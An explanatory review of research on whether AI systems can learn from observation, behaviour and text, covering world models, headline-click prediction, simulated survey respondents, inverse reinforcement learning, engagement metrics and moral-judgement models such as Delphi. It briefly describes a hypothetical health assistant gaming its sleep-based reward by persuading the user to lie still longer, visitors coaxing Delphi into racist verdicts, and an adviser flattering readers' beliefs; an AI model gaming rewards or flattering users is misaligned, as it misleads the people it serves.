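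Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit model failed because of its design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. The model never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues instead trained a model on the coordinates themselves, adding noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

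With these changes, the model learned to fit Kepler's ellipses. To get Newton's forces, the researchers also had to limit how far back the model could look. Over short time steps, Newton's law needs only the last two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose an object moves along a line from 10 to 12 in one time step. Without a force, it would be at 14 after the next step. If it is at 13.5 instead, the acceleration was −0.5. A model that receives only recent positions has to estimate something like this acceleration, while a model with a long history can fit a curve to past positions and extend it.

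The reply shows that a transformer can learn the right law from observations. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for, and they shortened the history because Newton's law needs only a short one. They fairly describe their changes as simple and general, but a scientist who didn't know the law would not know how much history to keep. More observations alone would probably not have fixed the original model, which had already trained on 20 billion tokens of noiseless data.

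### Learning from consequences

Video shows a system what happens, but not whether its own decisions were good. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

One argument for training on observation is that human data limits how capable a model can become. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text that is good enough to improve a strong model, and that text can't contain theorems or discoveries nobody has made yet. Human ratings are also limiting because raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. If a model proposes a better treatment that experts wrongly think is worse, their ratings will train the model to stop proposing it.

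Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof-checking program to find which ones worked.

Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton want the score to come from measured signals, which they call grounded rewards. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People's reports also count if they describe a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty gives this kind of signal, while an expert who only reads the recipe does not.

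A reward based on a measurement is only as reliable as that measurement. An assistant rewarded for the amount of sleep a wristband records could raise its score by persuading the user to lie still for longer, even if the user slept no more.

Silver and Sutton expect problems like this and suggest letting the user's satisfaction adjust how the assistant combines its signals. That would help when the user can tell that something is wrong, but less with sleep, because users overestimate it too. It also leaves open whether any measured reward can represent what is good for a person.

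Learning from consequences is also slow and sometimes dangerous. A program can check millions of proofs quickly, but a drug trial takes years. Silver and Sutton think this delay could limit how quickly AI improves itself. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

### Language as other people's experience

The strongest reason to keep training on text is that people learn most of what they know from others. Nobody has to eat a death cap mushroom to find out that it is poisonous, because people who saw the effects passed on the warning. Language lets a learner use the results of experiments that would be too slow, expensive or deadly to repeat, and learn from events that can't happen again.

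Silver and Sutton use the history of science to argue the opposite. They point out that a system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people got past such ideas by testing them against the world. This is true, but the people who did the testing also relied on what others had written. Kepler used Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions to work out that the planets' orbits are ellipses, and Newton built on Kepler's published laws. AlphaProof likewise began with proofs that mathematicians had written.

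The limit is also less firm than the essay suggests. Text contains many findings that no one person has read together, so a model could reach a new conclusion by combining them. This makes text a good source of hypotheses, but checking those that nobody has tested still requires experience, such as an experiment, or a proof.

### Companies betting on observation

Investors have put large sums into these ideas. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing world models. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a wider group of start-ups and a researcher who turned away from language models after nearly eight years because he felt he was reaching a dead end.

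World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes models that generate and simulate three-dimensional scenes. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy the company with AMD shares. The companies expected to complete the sale by the end of the year if regulators approved it. World Labs' first product, Marble, builds scenes that users can download, and later versions will use its newest model, Atlas. Such scenes are useful for training robots, but they are not evidence about a real place. When the model builds a scene from a photograph of a room, it has to generate anything the photograph doesn't show, such as the area behind a sofa.

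Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company would use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September it was valued at $5 billion and had hired six additional "cofounders", according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The valuation shows what investors expect, but it is little evidence of whether the methods will work.

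### The predictions and the language models of 2026

LeCun's most specific prediction about text has failed. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this because it is so obvious. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. As with the colour of bananas, a model can infer the fact from passages in which writers take it for granted.

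His broader claim, that language models are a dead end, is harder to test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. The test is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover by acting. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored below 1 per cent. The new score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't deal with unfamiliar situations, although the games are far simpler than a kitchen.

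Recent mathematical work by an AI model bears on Silver and Sutton's prediction. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a program can check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors. If most of the results hold up, a system that started from human writing has gone beyond what people had written.

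That outcome fits part of Silver and Sutton's argument, because developers no longer rely on imitation alone. But it counts against the stronger idea that learning from human data is a detour, because the most capable systems so far have started from human writing and then improved on it through trial and error.

Neither result tests LeCun's claim about physical skill. A fair test would compare a system built on a current language model with one trained mainly on video, using the same robot and the same unfamiliar household tasks. The comparison with Octo came close, but Octo was a small model that imitated robot movements, so its failures are weak evidence of what the language models of 2026 could do with a robot arm.

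## Predicting people and inferring what they want from their behaviour

A system that learns from consequences, as Silver and Sutton propose, still needs to know which consequences people want. It could look for this in records of behaviour, but predicting what someone will do is a different task from inferring what they want. Suppose a regular customer at an office canteen takes cake for dessert three times in four and fruit otherwise. The kitchen only has to predict what she will take tomorrow, and it can check its prediction the next day. An assistant that orders her lunch has to infer what she wants, which is harder because she may be trying to give up cake, and her later choices can't settle whether the assistant was right.

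### Which headline will people click?

A developer can ask a language model to predict what people will do, or first train it on records of their past behaviour. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compared the two approaches using headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to see different headlines for the same article, so a clear difference in click rates most likely came from the headline.

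The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on tests from before October 2014. The prompt listed an article's headlines as options A, B and so on, and training moved the model's probability for each letter towards that headline's share of the summed click rates. If two headlines had click rates of 1.2 and 0.3 per cent, the targets were 0.8 and 0.2. They then counted how often each method picked the headline with more clicks in 2,892 pairs from later tests.

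| Method | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier on sentence embeddings, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Better prompting did little to close the gap. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, reached 73.7 per cent on a sample of 600 pairs when it reasoned at length, with five votes on each pair. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 71.2 per cent when its prompt included ten similar solved examples. The models seem to have been limited more by missing information about this audience than by their ability to reason about it.

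Headlines with a question mark usually got fewer clicks than alternatives without one. Before it was trained on clicks, Qwen3-8B favoured these headlines when asked, but after training it avoided them about as much as readers did. Opus 5.5 leaned against them less than half as strongly as readers did. Jung and An think Qwen3-8B's answers before training reflect what people say they prefer, but this explanation is untested because they did not ask any readers which headlines they would click.

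The study is a preprint by two researchers at a company, Sigmine, and covers one publisher more than a decade ago. The test pairs all had a clear winner, and only 67 per cent of the later tests yielded such a pair, so accuracy on a typical pair would probably be lower. The gap between asking a model and training one is large enough that these doubts don't undermine it. But a publisher would need many tests of its own to benefit from training, since accuracy fell to 77.8 per cent with a quarter of the training data.

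Jung and An call the second method grounding, although it puts the behaviour into the model's parameters and gives the user no record to check.

### Where training on behaviour helped less

The researchers repeated the comparison with news clicks, time spent watching short videos, and likes per view. These results come from different samples, so only the two figures within each row can be compared with each other.

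| Behaviour and information given | Claude Sonnet, asked | Qwen3-8B, trained on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| News click, headlines only | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News click, with the reader's history | 38.6% | 38.1% |
| Watch time, text only | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, with the viewer's history | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes per view, title only | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| Likes per view, with text describing frames | 61.7% | 79.1% |

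For news, where guessing would be right 22 per cent of the time, the reader's history improved both methods by about nine percentage points and left them equally accurate. A strong model can apparently use a list of someone's past clicks without special training. When that list is in an assistant's context window, the user can also trace the assistant's answer to evidence.

Neither method predicted watch time much better than chance. A title holds little information about whether a video stays interesting or whether something interrupts the viewer. Training helped most with predicting likes, but a method that used only the video's length was right 68.6 per cent of the time, close to the trained model's result from titles. When the researchers compared new videos of matching length, they could not confirm the trained model's advantage.

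### Predicting choices between gambles

Models can also mispredict people's choices when they are built on the assumption that people maximise expected value. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone who maximises expected value will choose it over a certain $5, but many people take the $5.

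Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximised expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with what people chose, so they were useful but greatly overestimated how rationally people choose.

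This happened only with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its correlation with the expected-value choice was 0.28, and its predictions of people were worse. The researchers also asked it to predict monkeys' choices, and those predictions were closer to what the people had chosen.

Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes many mistakes from published text, which leaves models with too good an impression of human reasoning. The reasoning step may matter more, since a model that writes out its reasoning about a gamble will naturally calculate the expected value. Training on behaviour helps, as it does with headlines. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model fine-tuned on the same collection of choices predicted people about as well as models designed for the purpose.

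The models in that test date from 2024. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard and a premium product. Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat instead of a practical need. On average, such changes of context more than doubled how often the models chose it. People shift in the same direction, so these models do not choose by calculation alone.

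The resemblance was fairly superficial. According to the theory of human choice that the researchers used, someone buying a treat pays more attention to quality and less to price. Across the ten models they could analyse this way, only 26 per cent of model-context combinations showed both changes. However, the experiment had the models make their own choices, so it does not test how well they would predict a shopper's.

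### Predicting which life people would choose

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) found much better predictions, but of hypothetical choices. The researchers gave Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers varied details such as income and age at death. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing any results, so it could not have learned the answers from their work.

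When each option is chosen about half the time, the correlation equals the share of cases in which two answers agree minus the share in which they disagree. The choices of two people who saw the same pair correlated at 0.22, which means they agreed 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's choices correlated with a person's at 0.33 when it answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, so they predicted a person's choices better than another person's did.

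Part of the reason is that people answer inconsistently. When they saw the same pair four weeks later, their two answers had a correlation of only 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues explain this by assuming that people follow their real preference 70 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random, since 0.70 × 0.70 is 0.49. GPT-5.4 follows its own pattern about 91 per cent of the time when it answers directly. On average, 80 per cent of people really prefer one of the two lives and 20 per cent the other. A model that always knew the majority's preference would then reach about:

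0.70 × 0.91 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.38

GPT-5.4's 0.33 is close to that limit, which suggests that it nearly always identified the more popular life. It learned little about individuals, and adding a person's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight attitude questions did not meaningfully improve the result.

When the model answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Reasoning before answering improved its predictions but made it less accurate at estimating how people trade income against a longer life.

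The life stories test stated preferences, and people write a great deal about which lives they admire or pity, so a text-trained model has plenty of evidence about such judgements. It has much less evidence about which of two nearly identical headlines attracted more clicks, because the clicks were recorded in a publisher's log. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the studies, although no one has yet given people the same choice both as a question and as a real decision and compared a model's predictions with each set of responses.

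### Simulated respondents

Companies and researchers now ask models to answer surveys as particular kinds of people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. They gave four models a respondent's characteristics, such as age, education and politics or country, and asked how that person would answer. They compared the models with simple predictors, including a table of the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics.

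No model beat the best simple predictor, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Their answers also depended far too much on people's identity. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. A company using these answers to choose which customer group to target would have chosen the wrong one in at least half of the cases tested.

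Choi and colleagues found that the models they tested also exaggerated the link between believing a false claim and being willing to share it. Among real people, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.61 across surveys. People share things they don't believe for fun or to show which side they are on, so a simulation of how rumours spread would go wrong if it treated every sharer as a believer.

More information about each person can improve predictions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a project that built simulations from long interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The paper also describes a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects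 found in people, but they also showed effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. A researcher who relied on the models would confirm many hypotheses that are probably false.

Hullman and colleagues recommend calibrating simulations with real answers when the result has to be reliable. In its simplest form:

corrected average = model's average for everyone + average of (person's answer − model's answer) for a sample

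Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of a large group would buy a product. In a random sample of that group, it predicts that 58 per cent would buy, but only 40 per cent do. The corrected estimate for the whole group is 60 + (40 − 58), or 42 per cent. This is more precise than an estimate from the sample alone only if the model tends to be right about who buys, and the method still needs data from real people.

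Predicting behaviour without records of it is hard for people too. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) used data from four digital health programmes, three of which helped people to stop smoking. They asked models and human raters to predict, for example, how much effort someone with low motivation would make after receiving a message from a coach. The models did as well as the human raters, but predictions based on the users' real behaviour were better than both.

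### Working back from choices to preferences

Even a perfect prediction of the canteen customer's behaviour would not establish what the customer wants. The main technical approach to inferring what people want is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function, which scores every outcome, to produce behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse, producing a reward function from behaviour.

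People don't always choose the same thing, so researchers usually assume noisy choice. If r is the reward for a dish, the probability that the customer takes cake is:

P(cake) = exp(β × r for cake) / [exp(β × r for cake) + exp(β × r for fruit)]

The number β stands for her rationality. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a high β she nearly always takes the dish she prefers. Dividing the probability of cake by the probability of fruit gives:

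P(cake) / P(fruit) = exp(β × gap), where the gap is the reward for cake minus the reward for fruit

She takes cake three times in four, so the ratio is 3, and β × gap must equal ln 3, or about 1.10. Many combinations fit:

| Rationality (β) | Gap | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | Cake |
| 2 | 0.55 | Cake, by half as much |
| −1 | −1.10 | Fruit, but she tends to choose against her preference |

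An assistant can ignore the difference between a β of 1 and a β of 2 if it only has to order her dessert, but not if it has to weigh her enjoyment of cake against its price. Negative rationality is a crude description of someone with a habit she would gladly lose.

Watching her for another year would make the 75 per cent figure more precise, but it would not separate β from the gap. Offering her more kinds of dessert would not help either, because her choices would be the same if the signs of β and every gap were reversed together.

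### Why no amount of behaviour is enough

Researchers knew from the start that behaviour does not determine a reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives several reasons. If all outcomes have the same reward, all behaviours are equally good. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. The observed behaviour may also be the best choice under two quite different reward functions, as when someone takes the only bus that passes both the gym and the bakery. An observer can resolve that last case by watching the person in other situations, provided the person always chooses well.

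Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is much worse when the person may choose badly. They separate a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. An explanation of behaviour π is any pair for which:

p(R) = π

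Their first theorem states that for every behaviour and every reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. So even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function. An assistant could therefore correctly predict every dessert a person would choose and still order one they don't want.

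Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations then do very well:

- The customer wants nothing, and behaves as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
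- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always fails.

Each absurd explanation needs only a few instructions beyond a description of the person's behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify how large her biases are and when they appear. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simpler explanations therefore seems to favour the absurd ones. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, with the rewards and the planner both reversed, that is almost exactly as simple.

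Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as a mistake (normative assumptions). Observation alone can't supply them.

### Replies to the impossibility result

Critics have questioned whether the sensible explanation is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but label the claim a conjecture. If goals and habits actually produce a person's behaviour, then the shortest description of the behaviour may include them, much as Newton's law helps give a short description of where the planets are. This is a reasonable objection to the claim about absurd explanations, but it is much weaker against the mirror image, which needs only a few extra instructions to reverse the signs.

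Another response accepts the impossibility result and looks for weak assumptions that would avoid it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that a system could identify people's reward function if they were fully rational and it could choose which tasks to set them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes weaker assumptions. It uses observations of a person doing several tasks and assumes that the same biases affect all of them. This alone does not avoid the impossibility result, because the opposite reward function combined with negative rationality would still explain the behaviour in every task. The paper therefore also assumes that the person is not too far from rational, which rules out negative rationality.

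Such assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far behaviour may differ from each of the common models of choice before the inferred reward is wrong. It also describes the relation between people's preferences and their behaviour as practically impossible to capture in a simple model. A user can at least ask which model a system uses and what would happen if that model were wrong.

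People infer each other's wishes every day, so they must share assumptions that work fairly well. Models trained on text seem to have learned these assumptions. Liu and colleagues gave models 47 observations of someone choosing one set of objects over others and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. Text may therefore supply some of the assumptions that behaviour alone can't. But people tend to assume that others choose rationally, and a model that does the same will mistake a bad habit for a preference.

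The simplest remedy is to ask people what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that telling an assistant you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days so that it can learn from watching. The canteen customer could say she is trying to eat less cake. Her statement, like her behaviour, is evidence that needs interpretation, since she may only think she ought to want fruit.

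### Engagement and what people want on reflection

Websites face the same problem on a large scale, because they mostly learn what people want from clicks, likes and time spent. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model users as having impulsive and reflective sides with different preferences.

A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose each video is worth v to the user's reflective side and costs c in time. After each video, impulse carries the user on to the next with probability p, and otherwise the user stops. Then:

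expected number of videos = 1 / (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − c) / (1 − p)

If p is 0.9, the user watches ten videos on average. With c = 2, the reflective side gains 10 from the session if v = 3 and loses 10 if v = 1, but the log shows ten videos in both cases. A company that raised p would see more viewing either way, but in the second case it would make the user worse off. If someone deletes the app to avoid this, the deletion is better evidence of what they want than the hours they spent on it.

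In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement on Twitter reflects what users want. They collected posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for users in early 2023, along with posts the same users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users slightly preferred its choices overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users wanted in general, but a poor one for political content.

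Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Whether that would be good for them or for anyone else is a moral question that neither kind of preference settles.

Stated and revealed preferences can each mislead. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of people who consider life priceless but don't fasten their seat belts. Economists have estimated the value people place on a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But the people who take those jobs are unusual, and few people judge small changes in risk well. People's general statements also don't always match their reactions to particular cases. Jung and An cite a study in which people's stated priorities for AI answers only weakly predicted which answers they rewarded.

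### What people had the chance to choose

A log also depends on what somebody decided to show users. Suppose 10 per cent of a site's users are gardeners. Gardeners click on a gardening video 20 per cent of the time, and everyone else 2 per cent. Both groups click on a cooking video 10 per cent of the time. The site's recommender, the program that chooses what each user sees, shows the gardening video to 900 gardeners and 100 other users.

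| Video | Click rate in the log | Click rate if shown to random users |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Cooking | 10% | 10% |

Someone who treated the log as a record of what users like would conclude that gardening is the more popular subject. If the recommender learned from these clicks, it might show gardening to more people who don't care for it.

An analyst who knows how the recommender chose its viewers can correct the figure. A random group of 1,000 users would contain 100 gardeners and 900 others, instead of 900 gardeners and 100 others, so each gardener's click counts for one-ninth and each click from the others counts for nine. The 180 clicks from gardeners become 20 and the 2 clicks from others become 18, which gives the correct 3.8 per cent. But nearly half of that total comes from two clicks, and one more or fewer would change it noticeably. If the recommender had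 shown the video only to gardeners, no weighting could recover what the others would have done.

Showing options at random avoids the problem. Upworthy randomised its headlines, which makes Jung and An's headline results more trustworthy than their results for news and likes, where the logs also reflect what a recommender showed. Even a random test covers only the options in it. The canteen's records can't show whether the customer would have preferred yoghurt, because the canteen has never sold it.

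## Answering moral questions from what people have written

A record of what people chose doesn't show whether they chose rightly. Writing is more useful for that question because people do much of their moral thinking in words, as when they make promises, pass laws, file complaints, confess and apologise. A reader can directly assess a written argument about whether a shift pattern is fair, whereas a sentence about a fridge's temperature only reports something that an instrument could measure better. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theory that people use language to start, maintain and revise moral norms.

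A model can at least learn from people's writing what they believe is right. It is less clear whether it can also learn what is right. Suppose a developer trained a model only on text printed in the United States before 1850. The model could report accurately that many writers defended slavery. If it treated the most common view as the answer, it could easily be wrong about whether slavery was right. But the same text would include the abolitionists' arguments, so a reader who weighed the arguments instead of counting the writers could do better.

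### Delphi and the judgement of the crowd

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, put a program called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an action and Delphi replied with a moral verdict. As its makers explained in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they fine-tuned a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements they assembled from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from online forums, and crowd workers supplied many of the verdicts.

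Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an example entry from this kind of dataset in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. The situation is reminding a co-worker who crashed into your car to pay for the repair. An annotator adds the general rule that people who crash into someone's car should pay for it, and the verdict "You should."

Delphi matched human judgements about 90 per cent of the time, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Its answers could also change with context. It rated ignoring a phone call from your boss as "bad", and still bad "during workdays", but justifiable "if I'm in a meeting".

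Visitors soon found worse answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. People also easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required visitors to tick three boxes before asking anything.

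Liu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such mistakes occur because a model fine-tuned on moral judgements does well on a new case mainly when its training data included a similar one. One dataset labels both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" as matters of respect for authority, although their wording has almost nothing in common. When the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to assign such labels, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 210,000 barely improved its accuracy on new situations. Its accuracy approached 100 per cent on a comparison task, telling positive film reviews from negative ones. BERT is old, so current models may do better.

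Zeerak Talat and co-authors published a broader critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a few weeks after the launch. They questioned whether the Norm Bank was a suitable basis for moral judgement and whether it was as diverse as its makers claimed. They also argued that averaging many people's verdicts leads to contradictions. Their underlying objection, quoted from the scholar Mike Ananny, is that "ethical inquiry in any domain is not a test to be passed".

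The 90 per cent figure measures agreement with the people who supplied or checked the verdicts. If those people share a prejudice, a model that repeats it scores higher. Delphi's makers trained it on descriptions of what people think is right, but its website presented its answers as verdicts on what is right.

The team later collected more judgements to train a revised version, Delphi+. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), more narrowly presents Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States. It also acknowledges bias and limited awareness of other cultures. This answers much of the critique, because Delphi can predict Americans' judgements accurately even if those judgements are wrong. People now take their moral questions to general-purpose assistants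 instead of Delphi.

### Advice that readers rate highly

These assistants give reasons as well as verdicts, and readers often like them. In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

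The result shows that a text-trained system can produce moral advice that ordinary readers find at least as good as a respected professional's. It doesn't show that the advice was correct, because the only measure of correctness was the readers' opinion. Readers may reward clear prose, a sympathetic tone or agreement. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025), a psychology study, found that people judge an AI system's moral verdicts partly by whether they match their own beliefs. An adviser who always confirmed readers' existing beliefs would probably get excellent ratings, but would be useless to readers whose beliefs were wrong.

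A harder test would measure whether the advice changes when someone points out a fact the adviser missed, or whether readers who disagree with a conclusion still think the reasons are good. High ratings still matter because people are more likely to follow advice they trust.

### Moral concepts inside the model

Researchers have also used probes to find out how models represent moral concepts. Two studies from 2026 rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several separate concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together because they bind communities.

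Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes on small models from the OLMo family. Each probe learned to tell sentences about one concern from neutral sentences on the same topic. A linear probe's weights define a direction among the model's activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions shows how related they are:

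cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At a typical layer, the six moral directions averaged 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson built six probes in the same way for properties such as tense and topic, and these averaged 0.013. The model therefore represents the six concerns as distinct but related. The study has no control to separate emotion from morality, so the relation might come from emotional language in general.

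The six directions did not fall into the theory's two groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. Six concerns can form two groups of three in only ten ways, and the predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth. The study therefore gives no support to the theory's division, but it is weak evidence against it and can't rule out a small effect. With only ten possible groupings, even a perfect match would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance, and researchers usually require less than one in twenty.

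Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure reflects statistical patterns in the text the models learned from. That is likely for models trained on text, but it is an inference, because the evidence comes from the models and not from measurements of the text.

Yu and colleagues didn't find the two groups in 14 larger models either. In 12 of them, fairness lay closer to authority than to care. Surveys of people in different societies don't reliably produce the two groups, so this result need not mean that the models learned morality badly.

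They also tested whether the models use these representations. Adding a concern's direction to a model's activations raised its score for that concern on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change in score was close to proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. As in the Othello experiments, an intervention like this is stronger evidence that a model uses a representation than a probe's accuracy is.

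Moral categories were harder to separate in real writing than in test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were almost perfect on short sentences that a language model had written for the purpose. When Yu and colleagues projected Reddit posts onto their moral directions, the best model before assistant training averaged an AUROC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. The tests differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason not to expect clean moral categories in ordinary prose.

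The models in Yu and colleagues' study had these representations of moral concepts before developers trained them as assistants, so predicting text was enough to produce them. This is good evidence that models learn from text how people's moral concepts relate to one another, but weak evidence that their moral verdicts are right, since a person can tell loyalty from fairness and still betray a friend.

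### Learning a value or a surface preference

A model that learns from examples of approved choices might learn the value behind them or some other feature they happen to share. Suppose an assistant sees someone repeatedly choose doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. The assistant should be able to recommend a specialist who explains things well, but it might instead recommend any family doctor.

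In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test around this problem. They wrote choices between imaginary AI tools, each combining a value with a superficial feature such as formal or informal language. The values included moral duties such as justice and avoiding harm.

| Stage | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples: the user always picks option 1 | Avoids harm, formal | Just, informal |
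| Test: which will the user pick? | Avoids harm, informal | Just, formal |

In the examples, the value and the style predict the user's choice equally well. The test separates them, so a model that picks option 1 is following the value. The score is the share of tests in which the model does this:

score = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

Nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.30, and all scored below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. They followed the style about seven times in ten. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, possibly because the written reasoning kept mentioning the superficial features. An explicit instruction to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33.

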